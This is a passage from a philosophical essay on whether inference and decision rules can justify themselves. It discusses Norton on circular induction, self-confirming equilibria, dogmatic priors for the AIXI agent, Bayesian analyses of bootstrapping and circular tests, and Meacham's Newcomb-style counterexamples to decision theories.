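This shows only that ordinary logic never in fact goes wrong, not that it couldn't, and Huber claims no more. In the other direction, he gives a deductive proof that induction will eventually settle on the correct generalizations if all the relevant facts come in sooner or later. He argues that the two arguments aren't circular, because one justifies deduction as a way of never going from truth to falsehood, and the other justifies induction as a way of eventually settling on the correct generalizations. He doesn't claim to have justified both together.

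The inductive test is useful to someone who doubts a rule of logic but trusts induction. A counterinductivist could look at the same record of success and expect modus ponens to fail next time. To recognize the wet street as a counterexample, a person also has to see already that "it rained" and "it didn't rain" can't both be true. Huber's test does better than Haack's two proofs because it can count against a rule, but it can't help someone who doubts everything at once.

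### Norton's circles of facts

Norton accepts that rules can't justify themselves, but denies that induction depends on general rules. On his theory, particular facts justify particular inferences. Marie Curie examined one sample of radium chloride and inferred that all samples would have crystals of the same form. According to Norton's 2025 summary of his book, her inference was justified by what chemists had already discovered about crystals, rather than by a rule about examined and unexamined cases. Those discoveries need support from other facts, which need support too, and in a developed science, tracing this support eventually leads back to the original facts.

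He argues that such circles can be harmless, and that a critic has to say what harm a given circle does. It may produce a contradiction or leave something undetermined. *Circularity* (Norton, 2020), an early version of one of the book's chapters, gives an example that does neither. The black and white parts of a yin-yang symbol are equal in area, and the white part is whatever the black part leaves over. Each area depends on the other, yet if the whole symbol has an area of 1, each part must be a half. If we knew only that the two parts were equal, they could be any size. Requiring a rule to support itself is like knowing only that the parts are equal, because too many different rules meet the requirement.

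The chemist John Dalton was stuck in an undetermined circle at the start of the nineteenth century. He needed the relative weights of hydrogen and oxygen atoms to work out the formula for water, but he needed the formula to work out the weights. His evidence fitted H₂O, HO and HO₂ equally well, and he picked HO. Chemists took more than fifty years to find the further evidence that showed the formula was H₂O.

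Half of the carbon-14 in an object decays every 5,730 years, so researchers can calculate the object's age if they know how much it contained originally. They first assumed that the original level was the same as in similar objects today, but the radiocarbon dates they got disagreed with the historians' dates. They then used objects of known age to work out how the level had varied, and drew up a calibration curve. Historical and radiocarbon dates now support each other.

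Part of that agreement is weak evidence, because researchers drew the curve to fit the historians' dates. The agreement is stronger evidence when the curve also gives the right age for objects that weren't used to draw it. The curve could have given the wrong ages for those objects, and the original assumption about carbon levels did fail. Carbon measurements can expose such errors because they don't depend on the circular reasoning.

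Critics have asked how such a structure could get started. Tom Kelly imagined a person who has only observations and wants to make a first inference beyond them, but has no general fact to justify it. Norton replies that scientists adopt a hypothesis provisionally, much as builders hold up an unfinished arch with a wooden frame, and must later find independent support for it or give it up.

Julien Tricard raised a related worry in a review to which Norton replied in 2025. A claim can pass on support only if it already has some, and in a circle no claim has it first. Norton answers that the two sides of an arch hold each other up, and that if this conflicts with general theories about what depends on what, he trusts his own account more. That won't persuade anyone who shares Tricard's worry. Norton gives a better answer in his 2026 reply to another group of commentators, where the arch stands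 on a base of evidence. The evidence and one claim together support a second claim, and the evidence and the second claim together support the first, so neither claim has to be the original source of support.

One of those commentators, Raphael Scholl, wanted more assurance that all the circles in a developed science are harmless. Norton says that only a complete examination of the science could provide it, and that no single person could do this. But scientists collectively can, and anyone who found an arbitrary, unsupported element in an established theory could become famous for it. Norton takes the long survival of established theories as strong evidence that they contain no such element.

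Survival is good evidence only if people are looking for faults and have observations that could reveal them, since astrology has also lasted a long time. *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference* gives the example of dowsing, the search for underground water or metal with a forked stick. Dowsing was already controversial in the sixteenth century, and each piece of evidence against it made its defenders' other claims harder to support, but its scientific credibility took centuries to collapse.

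## Dogmatic priors: how any policy can look best to the agent that follows it

Some false beliefs last because they give the people who hold them a reason never to do what would prove them wrong. Dry holes, for example, are evidence against dowsing only if somebody digs them. People with such beliefs may still reason without error, conditionalizing on all their evidence and following expected utility theory exactly, because the proof by Pettigrew and colleagues that the theory recommends itself works for any credences, including terrible ones.

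### A buyer with bad credences

Take a bet like Verity's on the tennis player, with a prize of 1 unit of utility and a price equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. An agent buys it if the price is below q, her credence in the event she is betting on. If the event has probability r, buying at price t brings an average gain of r − t. Averaging over all the prices, and counting a refusal as 0, gives her strategy an expected gain of

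rq − q²/2.

| | Buying below 0.9 | Buying below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected gain if the probability is 0.9 | 0.405 | 0.085 |
| Expected gain if the probability is 0.1 | −0.315 | 0.005 |

An agent with credence 0.9 uses the top row. She expects to gain 0.405 from her own strategy and only 0.085 from the strategy of someone with credence 0.1, so she prefers to act on her own credence. If the true probability is 0.1, she would lose 0.315 on average and the other person would gain 0.005.

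The agent with credence 0.1 uses the bottom row and also approves of her own strategy. Each thinks the other's strategy is worse than her own by 0.32. In general, someone with credence r expects to lose (r − q)²/2 by acting on q instead, which is zero only if q equals r. The agent with credence 0.9 gives herself a score 81 times as high as the other agent gives herself, but only because she thinks the event is likelier, so the size of these scores doesn't show whose strategy is better either. Levinstein's *A Pragmatist’s Guide to Epistemic Utility* connects losses of this kind with strictly proper scoring rules, which are measures of error by which every agent expects her own credence to do better than any other.

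Experience can correct the agent with credence 0.9. Suppose the tennis player actually wins one match in ten. The agent can watch the matches whether or not she buys, so conditionalization will lower her credence unless she started out nearly certain. Her mistake is much harder to correct if what she sees depends on what she does.

### Never trying the better option

Suppose an agent can stay where she is, which yields 0.1 a day, or leave for good. She has credence 0.95 that leaving will yield 0 every day and credence 0.05 that it will yield 1 every day. Leaving has an expected value of 0.05 a day, half of what she gets by staying, so she should stay according to expected utility theory. In fact, leaving would yield 1 a day.

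She stays and receives 0.1. Both of her hypotheses about leaving predict this, so her credences remain at 0.95 and 0.05, and she makes the same choice the next day. She stays for ever, receiving a tenth of what she could have had, and every prediction she makes about her own results comes true.

The permanence of the loss she fears matters here. Suppose instead that she could come back after a day and had three days left. Staying all three days would be worth 0.3. Leaving on the first day and then choosing whichever option proved better would be worth 0.05 + 0.29 = 0.34, so she would leave and discover her mistake. If she can't come back, having more days doesn't help, because leaving is worth 0.05 a day however many there are.

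### Self-confirming equilibrium

Game theorists, who study choices whose results depend on what other people choose, call a situation like this a self-confirming equilibrium (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993, *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*). Each player's strategy is the best response to her beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are correct about everything that happens during play. Her beliefs about what would happen if someone acted differently may be false. A Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in the field, requires those beliefs to be correct as well. In a self-confirming equilibrium, the players can repeat the game indefinitely without seeing anything that contradicts their beliefs.

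*Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) gives a simplified example about inflation. A government values low unemployment at 2 and low inflation at 1. It could have both, because in this model unemployment stays low whatever the government does. But the government believes that low inflation would cause high unemployment, so it expects only 1 from low inflation and chooses high inflation, which gives it 2. (The article prints this payoff as 1, but its own figures add up to 2.) Each year the government sees high inflation and low unemployment, which is consistent with its beliefs.

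Occasional departures from the usual policy don't always expose the error. In another example, two countries grant monopolies to foreign investors. Occasionally a socialist government in one country refuses, and the investor moves all its money to the other. Economists compare the two countries and conclude that monopolies attract investment. If both countries refused at once, the investor would stay in both, and each would produce a total benefit of 4 instead of the usual 3. But this never happens in the model, so the departures that do occur make the false belief look better supported.

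Fudenberg and Levine also simulated an agent who chooses between a familiar option worth 0 and a new one that pays 1 or −1 each time. When she wrongly expected the new option to be worth 0.5 on average, she tried it and eventually gave it up. When she wrongly expected it to be worse than the familiar one, the result depended on how patient and how pessimistic she was.

| Average payoff she expects | True average payoff | Weight of each round relative to the one before | Discounted share of time on the better option |
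|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.506 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 |

Patience helped the mildly pessimistic agent about half the time, since a few unlucky results could still make her give up on the new option for good. It didn't help the more pessimistic agent, who never tried the new option.

Laboratory experiments suggest that people lose a good deal in this way. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. Players who offer too much don't know what they are giving up, because they never find out what a lower offer would have brought. Fudenberg and Levine report that these losses are three to five times as large as the losses players knowingly take when they reject low offers.

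*Superstition and Rational Learning* (2005) examines which false beliefs can survive even among patient people who learn rationally. Under the code of Hammurabi, a man accused of a crime had to leap into the river. If he drowned, his accuser took his house, and if he survived, the accuser was put to death. This deters false accusations only if people believe that the river drowns the guilty more readily than the innocent. If the law relied instead on a belief that lightning strikes criminals, patient young people would commit a few crimes to see what happened, and would learn that lightning strikes criminals no more often than anyone else. The belief about the river lasts longer because accusers can test it only after a crime. Crimes are rare when the law works, so someone who learned the truth by making a false accusation would seldom have a chance to use it.

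In the economists' model, a punished player loses some utility and keeps playing, so patience gives her a reason to test her beliefs. If lightning ended the game for anyone it struck, patience would no longer give her that reason. The agent who never leaves may therefore not be an exception, even though she could test her belief on any day.

### AIXI and its reference machine

An agent can hold a belief like this about every course of action except one, even if it starts with some credence in every possibility a computer could simulate. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, proposed in 2000, is a theoretical model of an ideally intelligent agent of this kind. No computer can carry out its calculations exactly. At each step, the agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. An environment is a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward after any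 history. AIXI begins with a universal prior, which gives positive credence to roughly every environment that a computer program could generate. It conditionalizes on what it sees and takes the action with the highest expected future reward, with later rewards discounted. A policy, the counterpart of a picking strategy, names an action for every possible history.

In the usual version of the prior, an environment's credence halves with each extra bit in the shortest program that generates it. The length of that program depends on the reference machine, an idealized general-purpose computer that runs the programs. An environment that takes three bits to generate on one machine might take a million on another.

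*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the universal prior as "not an arbitrary choice" and says AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward under this prior. The principles behind the prior favour short programs but leave the choice of machine open. The optimality result is a case of self-endorsement in expected utility theory, because it averages over environments using AIXI's own credences, just as the buyer with credence 0.9 used hers to average over prices.

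For prediction alone, the choice of machine matters much less. *Realism about the external world* (2026) explains that the probabilities from any two universal machines differ by at most a constant factor, so theorists treat the choice as largely insignificant and prove only results that hold for every machine. In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) mentions a related reply to worries about this choice, which is that the different priors converge as data accumulate.

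A predictor sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the action it took. Two agents with different priors may therefore come to agree completely about what will happen if they keep acting as they have, but disagree forever about what would happen if they acted differently.

### How to make AIXI follow any policy

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, use this gap to construct the "dogmatic prior". They start with any universal prior, even a sensible one, and any policy π that a computer could carry out. They then define an extra environment that behaves exactly as the original prior predicts as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, this environment sends it to "hell", where the reward is 0 forever.

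The new prior gives weight 1/2 to the extra environment and weight ε/2 to the original prior, where ε is a small positive number. The definition of a universal prior allows the weights to add up to less than 1. Divided by their sum, the weights are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). If ε is 1/19, they are 0.95 and 0.05, which match the credences of the agent who wouldn't leave.

While the agent follows π, the extra environment and the original prior make identical predictions, so no evidence can change these shares. The two actions compare as follows, where 1 is the highest possible future reward.

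- If the agent follows π, it can expect at least what the original prior expects from π. Call this amount V.
- If it deviates, it gets 0 in the extra environment and at most 1 otherwise, so it can expect at most ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε.

The agent therefore follows π whenever V is greater than ε. The exact theorem is that for any universal prior, any computable policy π and any ε above 0, there is another universal prior under which π's next action is the only optimal one whenever the agent has followed π so far and V is greater than ε. The proof assumes finitely many possible actions and observations, and a finite total of discounted rewards. If V falls to ε or below, the theorem no longer applies, and the agent may deviate from π because it has little reward left to lose.

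The dogmatic prior still gives some credence to every environment that had it before, so the agent would learn the truth if it ever saw evidence that distinguished the possibilities. But it never looks for that evidence, because it expects more reward from following π. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), proves a version of the theorem that doesn't require a single environment to imitate the whole prior. Instead, each environment gets a companion that behaves identically while the agent follows π and punishes any deviation, and the new prior gives far more weight to the companion than to the original environment.

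Suppose an agent must predict a string of bits, with a reward of 1 for each correct prediction, and π gets only every third bit right. With the dogmatic prior for π, AIXI also gets a third of the bits right, fewer than it would get by tossing a coin. If AIXI instead chooses among several levers with different payoffs, it can get stuck on any lever with an average payoff above zero. An agent that cares only about the next reward avoids this problem in the prediction task, because the threat of losing later rewards doesn't affect it.

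Leike and Hutter point out that the problem affects Bayesian agents generally, if we can choose the agents' priors freely. They mention one important exception, a class of environments where the agent can always get back to any situation and so can't fall into a permanent trap. In these environments, an agent that plans further and further ahead eventually acts optimally, whatever its prior. This fits the simpler case, where the agent had no reason to try leaving unless she could come back.

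Even with a dogmatic prior, AIXI's estimate of its own policy's future reward converges to the true value as it keeps following that policy. Someone checking the agent's forecasts of its own rewards would therefore find them increasingly accurate, but its estimates for the policies it rejects could stay wrong forever.

### Every policy is optimal by some standard

Leike and Hutter construct a second bad prior, the indifference prior, for an agent with two actions, 0 and 1, and a finite lifetime, say 1,000 steps. Their reference machine reads the first 1,000 bits of every program as instructions, one for each step. If a bit is 1, the machine swaps that step's action for the other one before passing it to the rest of the program. The prior gives every list of instructions equal weight, so the environment receives a random sequence of actions whatever the agent chooses. All policies therefore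 have the same expected reward, and AIXI may follow any of them, just as it could under the rule that permits everything.

A standard that doesn't depend on the prior might still distinguish good policies from bad ones. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet* uses this idea to support universal prediction. A predictor that does better on a particular source of data is easy to find, but it will probably do worse on others. Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal.

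Leike and Hutter prove that every other policy is Pareto optimal too, if the agent might face any computable environment. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must act differently after some shared history. Leike and Hutter describe a "buddy environment" that reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the agent acts as the given policy does and 0 for ever otherwise. The rival does worse there, so it isn't at least as good as the given policy in every environment. This holds even for a policy of always doing nothing. A ban on options that do worse in every state was enough to exclude minimizing expected utility as a decision rule, but a similar condition excludes no policy here, because the class of environments is so broad that it includes some that favour each policy.

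Another possible standard is a measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. It scores a policy by its average reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it has the same prior as the measure, since the score is then exactly what AIXI maximizes. Leike and Hutter show how much depends on that match:

- With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI's score on the original measure is as close as one likes to the lowest that any policy can get.
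- For any version of AIXI, some other universal prior gives it a score close to 0, while the best policies score close to 1.
- For any computable policy, including doing nothing, some universal prior gives it a score as close as one likes to the highest.

The measure is easy to rig. Consider an environment in which one first action leads to a reward of 1 for ever and any other leads to 0 for ever. Suppose a prior gives this environment a weight of 0.999 and divides the remaining 0.001 among all the others, which is enough for it to count as universal. A policy that begins with the favoured action then scores above 0.999, and any other policy scores below 0.001. The agent's later actions have little effect on its score.

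Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine. Someone with good reason to choose a particular prior can still use the measure to identify dogmatic agents, which will score badly. But AIXI's high score can't be that reason, because a dogmatic agent also gets the highest score on the measure that uses its own prior.

### Are these priors too contrived to matter?

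Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their bad priors are unnatural. No sensible programmer would design a computer on which the simplest program describes an environment that sends the agent to hell for disobeying π. But it is hard to define "natural" in a way that excludes such machines without begging the question.

Simplicity alone can't do this, because what counts as simple depends on the machine. One could also require that the machine and some ordinary reference machine can each simulate the other with few extra bits. This works well against the indifference prior, since simulating an ordinary machine on the bad one takes about one extra bit for each step of the agent's lifetime, or about 1,000 bits in the example.

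Limiting the number of bits that one machine needs to simulate the other works less well against the dogmatic prior. Simulating the ordinary machine on the dogmatic one takes at most −log₂ ε bits, rounded up, which is five bits for an ε of 0.05. The number of bits needed to simulate the dogmatic machine on the ordinary one depends mainly on how complicated π is, and doing nothing is a very simple policy. A strict limit in both directions would exclude dogmas about complicated policies, as well as dogmas that keep an agent obedient when it expects almost no reward. But with a limit of two bits on simulating the ordinary machine, the construction still works with an ε of 0.25, so the agent could remain stuck on a simple policy that yields 0.3. As Leike and Hutter note, a limit also leaves open which machine should be the ordinary one. If someone chose the dogmatic machine, it would pass the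 test because it needs no extra bits to simulate itself.

Defenders of AIXI can appeal to symmetry instead. In an ordinary programming language, a world that punishes everything except doing nothing takes about as much code to describe as a world that punishes doing nothing, so the two threats should roughly cancel out. This symmetry is a good reason to doubt that such a language would produce anything like a 95% credence in hell. But the argument relies on our sense of which languages are ordinary, and the defenders need to explain what makes a language ordinary.

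In 2010, Markus Müller tried to avoid choosing a machine by looking for a stable set of probabilities over universal machines, based on how likely they are to simulate one another. Such a set could have served as a neutral average, but he proved that none exists. One could also give every machine some weight and average over their priors. Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, proves that this yields exactly the same class of priors as choosing a single universal machine. Averaging therefore moves the choice from the machines to their weights, and badly chosen weights can still produce a bad prior. Young concludes that if some machines really are better suited to induction, a theory that favours them can't leave the weights arbitrary.

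Young also notes that an agent can make bad decisions even when the guarantees for universal prediction hold. Those guarantees put a finite limit on the total error for any given sequence, but a poor choice of machine can make the limit arbitrarily large. Theorists could restrict the theory of agents to conclusions that hold for every machine, as they do for prediction, but very little practical advice would remain, since every computable policy is close to optimal on some machine.

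Recent work treats the problem as unsolved. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses the dogmatic prior as its main example of how AIXI can fail to converge to optimal behaviour. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which extends AIXI to goals other than reward, says that objective optimality guarantees are hard to prove for agents meant to succeed in a very wide range of environments.

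The extreme examples are contrived, but the problem isn't limited to them. Laurent Orseau showed in 2010 that AIXI doesn't learn to act optimally in every computable environment, and Leike and Hutter argue that no universal prior makes it explore enough. Defining the prior with a natural universal Turing machine might make the resulting losses much smaller, though nobody has proved by how much. Giving the agent a separate reason to explore can help, but an agent with a dogmatic prior wouldn't choose to add one, because it expects the first exploratory step to lead to hell.

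## How much evidence a rule's approval of itself provides

An agent with a dogmatic prior and an agent with a sensible prior both approve of their own policies, so their approval doesn't show which prior is sensible. Self-endorsement might still be useful evidence about other rules. Doctors will use a test for an illness even if some healthy people test positive, as long as ill people test positive far more often. Similarly, the strength of self-endorsement as evidence depends on how often correct rules endorse themselves compared with incorrect rules.

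### Bayes's theorem and the two pass rates

Suppose a philosopher has credence 0.1 that a certain decision rule is correct, and hasn't yet worked out whether it recommends itself. She thinks a correct rule has a 0.95 chance of passing and an incorrect one a 0.90 chance. By Bayes's theorem, her credence after a pass should be

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.90) ≈ 0.105.

The pass has hardly changed her credence. If an incorrect rule had only a 0.20 chance of passing, the same result would have raised her credence to about 0.35. The table also shows her credence if the rule fails, and includes two cases in which correct rules pass only half the time.

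| Chance that a correct rule passes | Chance that an incorrect rule passes | Credence after a pass | Credence after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.053 |
| 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.345 | 0.007 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.217 | 0.065 |
| 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.058 | 0.357 |

In his 2023 draft, Pettigrew says that passing the test might not count for a rule, but that failing seems to count against it. With rates of 0.95 and 0.90 this is nearly right, since a failure almost halves her credence and a pass adds only half a percentage point. It can't be exactly right, because if correct rules fail less often than incorrect ones, they also pass more often, so a pass must count at least slightly in a rule's favour. The gain is small here because she expects a pass about nine times in ten, and her possible later credences must average out to her current one.

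The philosopher's rate for incorrect rules depends on how she divides her remaining credence of 0.9 among them, not on how many of them pass. If she gives 0.72 to rules that fail and 0.18 to rules that pass, her rate is 0.20. Infinitely many bad rules pass, because any rule that maximizes the expected value of a bounded function of utility does, but hardly anyone takes most of them seriously. Someone who takes the square-root rule more seriously than she does should have a higher rate, and should learn less from a pass.

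These calculations are for people who don't yet know whether the rule recommends itself. The answer is a mathematical fact once we specify the agent's expectations, and an ideal Bayesian would be certain of it from the start.

Repeating the test doesn't help either. In Elga's story, *Consumer Reports* put itself first for twenty-eight years. Editors who put themselves first to be consistent will do it every year, so the later rankings add no evidence to the first. If each ranking were instead an independent test, with pass rates of 0.95 for a reliable magazine and 0.90 for an unreliable one, all twenty-eight together would raise a reader's credence that the magazine is reliable from 0.1 to about 0.34.

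### Tests that cannot come out negative

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought it ridiculous to try to find out whether a man is honest by asking him. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains, the man would say yes whether he was honest or not. The probability of a yes is close to 1 in both cases, so his answer provides almost no evidence of his honesty.

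In 2000 Jonathan Vogel used a less obvious example to attack reliabilism, the view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's fuel gauge works, but she has never checked it and has no reason to believe or doubt that it works. One day she sees that the gauge reads "full" and so believes that the tank is full. She combines the two beliefs and concludes that the gauge was right this time. She does the same every day, whatever the reading, and after many days she infers that the gauge is reliable.

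Her eyes and the gauge are both reliable, so reliabilism counts her beliefs about the readings and about the tank as justified. She then seems justified in believing that the gauge works, although she has never checked it against anything else. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. The problem can arise even without her final generalization. If she knew at the start that the gauge was either always right or always wrong, she could deduce from a single reading that it was always right.

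Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects many theories besides reliabilism, because it arises whenever a theory lets a source justify someone's beliefs before she has any justification for thinking the source reliable. James van Cleve replied the next year that a theory immune to bootstrapping leads to scepticism.

Roxanne compares the gauge with a belief that she took from the gauge, so her procedure has a pass rate of 1 whether the gauge works or is broken. In Bayesian terms, even a thousand matches should leave her credence that the gauge works unchanged. Checking the gauge against a dipstick would provide evidence. Suppose a working gauge agrees with the dipstick 95% of the time, and a broken one points at random to one of five marks and so agrees 20% of the time. If her credence starts at 0.1, one agreement raises it to about 0.35, two to 0.71, and three to 0.92.

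Titelbaum, in *Tell Me You Love Me*, argues that part of what is wrong with bootstrapping is that Roxanne has nothing to lose. In his terms, someone who plans to investigate a claim by a definite later time has a no-lose investigation if three conditions hold:

1. She has no justification for the claim now.
2. She knows now that she won't have justification for its denial at the later time.
3. She knows now that if the claim is true, she will have justification for it at the later time.

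Titelbaum's story about a jester shows what is wrong with such an investigation. The King of England has heard from an unreliable source that a visiting jester is a ladies' man. He orders the jester to tell the court about his conquests. If the jester has made any, his tales must be true, and if he hasn't, he must invent convincing ones. The penalty for disobedience is death, and nobles who know the truth are there to expose him if he disobeys. The rumour and the tales are in fact true. If the King were justified in believing the tales, he would also be justified in believing the rumour. Titelbaum finds that absurd, because nobody should be able to justify a belief by arranging to receive favourable evidence.

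A Bayesian who conditionalizes can't have a no-lose investigation of this kind. If one possible result would raise her credence in a claim, another would have to lower it, but the King will hear convincing tales whether or not they are true. The problem arises for theories on which the truth of the tales, which the King can't detect, determines whether he is justified. Suppose he has to leave the room and knows that an earl will later tell him, in one word he can already predict, that the jester told plenty of tales. Oddly, these theories also imply that he would still have a reason to go and hear that word.

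Vogel had considered a similar diagnosis and doubted it, because whatever process a person uses to judge whether she is conscious can only give the answer yes, yet is surely reliable. Titelbaum replies that the first condition isn't met, because she already has justification for believing that she is conscious whenever she can ask. The reply seems right, but it also means that the process never takes her from doubt to justified belief, which is what people want from a test.

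Titelbaum allows some exceptions, for instance where someone will forget a reason for doubt before the later time. The requirement of a definite later time also matters. A mathematician who checks the positive integers one by one for some property will eventually find an example if there is one, but she can never learn this way that there is none. She isn't doing anything wrong, because she can't name a date by which she would have found an example.

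He lists several ways for a theory to rule out no-lose investigations. One is to deny that people are always justified in believing what follows from their justified beliefs, which blocks Roxanne's deduction. Another is to follow Crispin Wright and let people trust perception and other basic sources without evidence, so that they never lack the justification the first condition says they lack. A third is to hold that people who lack justification for a claim are always in a position to know that they lack it. Then, if the King listened to the tales and still lacked justification, he could infer that the rumour was false, since he knew that he would have justification if it were true. That contradicts the second condition unless he is bound to end up with justification. But if he already knows that he is bound to, he has justification before the jester begins, which contradicts the first condition.

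A rule that exempts itself from criticism will pass its own test whether or not it is a good rule, so someone who knows about the exemption learns nothing about the rule's quality from the result.

### Self-tests that could have failed

Some checks of a source against itself are more informative. Suppose a woman tests her memory by saying where ten things are in her house and then looking. A week later, she recalls that she got all ten right. Using that recollection to judge her memory is circular, but she might have recalled failures instead. If she recalled each result at random, with success and failure equally likely, she would recall ten successes only about once in a thousand tries. So she can compare how likely she was to recall ten successes if her memory works with how likely she was to do so if it doesn't.

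This is a good defence of some circular tests, but its strength depends on how her memory might be failing. Suppose she thinks her memory could be reliable, random or flattering. With a reliable memory, she gets each item right 95% of the time and recalls the results correctly. A random memory works as described above. With a flattering memory, she always recalls that she succeeded.

| Kind of memory | Credence before | Chance of recalling ten successes | Credence after |
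|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| Random | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Flattering | 0.1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The test almost rules out the possibility that her memory is random, and she is right to trust it more than before. But the probability that it is flattering rises by the largest factor, from 0.1 to 0.25, and recalling more tests of the same kind would favour that possibility further. To tell whether her memory is flattering or reliable, she needs something like a list written at the time.

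Testing whether a decision rule recommends itself can eliminate some candidates, but bad rules can pass too. Expected utility theory and the rule of minimizing expected utility both pass, so the test raises a person's credence in both and leaves the odds between them unchanged.

### Correct rules that might fail

If the argument that self-undermining rules are incorrect were sound in every setting, correct rules would approve of themselves at a rate of 1. But Meacham gives examples in which the leading versions of expected utility theory forbid their own strategies. Anyone who thinks one of those versions is correct must accept that a correct rule can fail to approve of itself.

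His example against evidential decision theory is a variant of Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. In the original, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box that always holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if a very accurate predictor foresaw that she would take only that box, and nothing if the predictor foresaw that she would take both. Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by the agent's credence in it given that she performs the act. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $11,000, so by this theory she should take one. Causal decision theory counts only what the act brings about. Because the predictor has already filled the boxes, taking both brings her $1,000 more whatever the closed box contains, so by this theory she should take both.

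Allan Gibbard and William Harper made the boxes transparent. The agent now sees what each box holds before she chooses, and both theories tell her to take both, because nothing she does is evidence about contents she can already see. The predictor foresees this, so followers of either theory usually find the first box empty and leave with $1,000. Now consider the strategy of taking only the first box, whatever it contains. Before the agent looks, evidential decision theory values that strategy at $990,000 and its own at $11,000, if the predictor is as accurate as before. It therefore forbids the strategy that it will follow. (The case excludes people whose plans would make a correct prediction impossible, such as someone who will take one box only if it is empty.)

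Meacham's example against causal decision theory is Satan's Apple, a puzzle from a 2004 paper by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces: a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on. He offers Eve the first piece after one minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he finishes within two minutes. Each piece gives her utility equal to its size. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from the Garden of Eden and loses 10 units of utility.

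No single piece determines whether Eve takes finitely or infinitely many. Whatever she does about the others, taking a given piece leaves her slightly better off, so causal decision theory recommends taking each one. She eats the whole apple, is expelled, and ends up at 1 − 10 = −9. Taking only the first 100 pieces would have given her almost 1, and causal decision theory ranks that strategy far above following its own recommendations. This doesn't contradict the proof that expected utility theory recommends itself, because the proof covers an agent who will face one choice from a list of possible ones, while Eve faces infinitely many choices and her penalty depends on all of them together.

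This kind of conflict can also arise without infinity. Meacham discusses a case from Reed Richter about a man in the desert, halfway between Damascus and Aleppo. Weeks ago, Death chose one of the two cities for their appointment, based on a reliable prediction of where the man would go. As the man walks towards one city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, so causal decision theory recommends turning round. He goes back and forth for four hours, thirsty and tired, until he has just enough time to reach the nearer city before jackals come out at nightfall. He could have foreseen all of this, and if he could commit himself at the outset, the same theory would recommend choosing a city and walking straight there.

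Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne blame Eve's problem on her inability to commit in advance, not on causal decision theory. If Satan let her commit to a finite number of pieces, causal decision theory would have her do so, and she would stay in Eden. An evidential decision theorist who could commit before looking into the transparent boxes would likewise commit to taking one. So both theories recommend themselves to agents who can commit in advance.

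Meacham answers that Eve doesn't have it. An agent with more options is in a different situation, and giving that agent good advice doesn't excuse giving Eve bad advice. Omniscience would also help, but nobody thinks a decision theory may give terrible advice to everyone who lacks it. Meacham also describes a rule that doesn't lead agents like Eve to disaster, so standard decision theory can't be excused on the grounds that every rule does. Under this rule, agents do whatever they would have bound themselves to do, judging by their initial credences. The rule has its own problems. It requires an agent to leave a visible $1,000 in the transparent box, and it requires the alcoholic to go to the bar because the best plan is to go and not drink. Meacham concludes only that the failures count against standard decision theory, which could still be the most plausible theory overall.

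### Rules that are better not to follow

Some philosophers don't think such failures count for much. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit called a theory self-effacing if it tells people to make themselves believe some other theory, and he argued that such a theory may still be true. In an example he borrowed from the economist Thomas Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so the robber can see that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational even though it makes him act irrationally.

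A defender of causal decision theory can describe Newcomb's problem in the same way. If the predictor has not yet made the prediction, and the agent's strategy will affect it, then under causal decision theory she should become someone who takes one box. Once the boxes are in front of her, she should take both. On this view, the theory is an account of which choices are rational, and whether a person is better off being someone who makes those choices is a separate question.

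Two requirements that seem reasonable conflict in the transparent-box case. The first is that a rational choice never leaves the agent worse off for certain, and the second is that a correct rule does not rank another strategy above its own. Someone who can see a million dollars in one box and a thousand in the other violates the first requirement if she takes only one box. A rule for maximizing money that meets the first requirement recommends taking both, so it violates the second if it is used to rank strategies before the prediction. Defenders of causal decision theory usually reject the second requirement, while Meacham's rule violates the first. Arguments between the two sides tend to end in a stalemate over intuitions, which the self-endorsement test was supposed to avoid.

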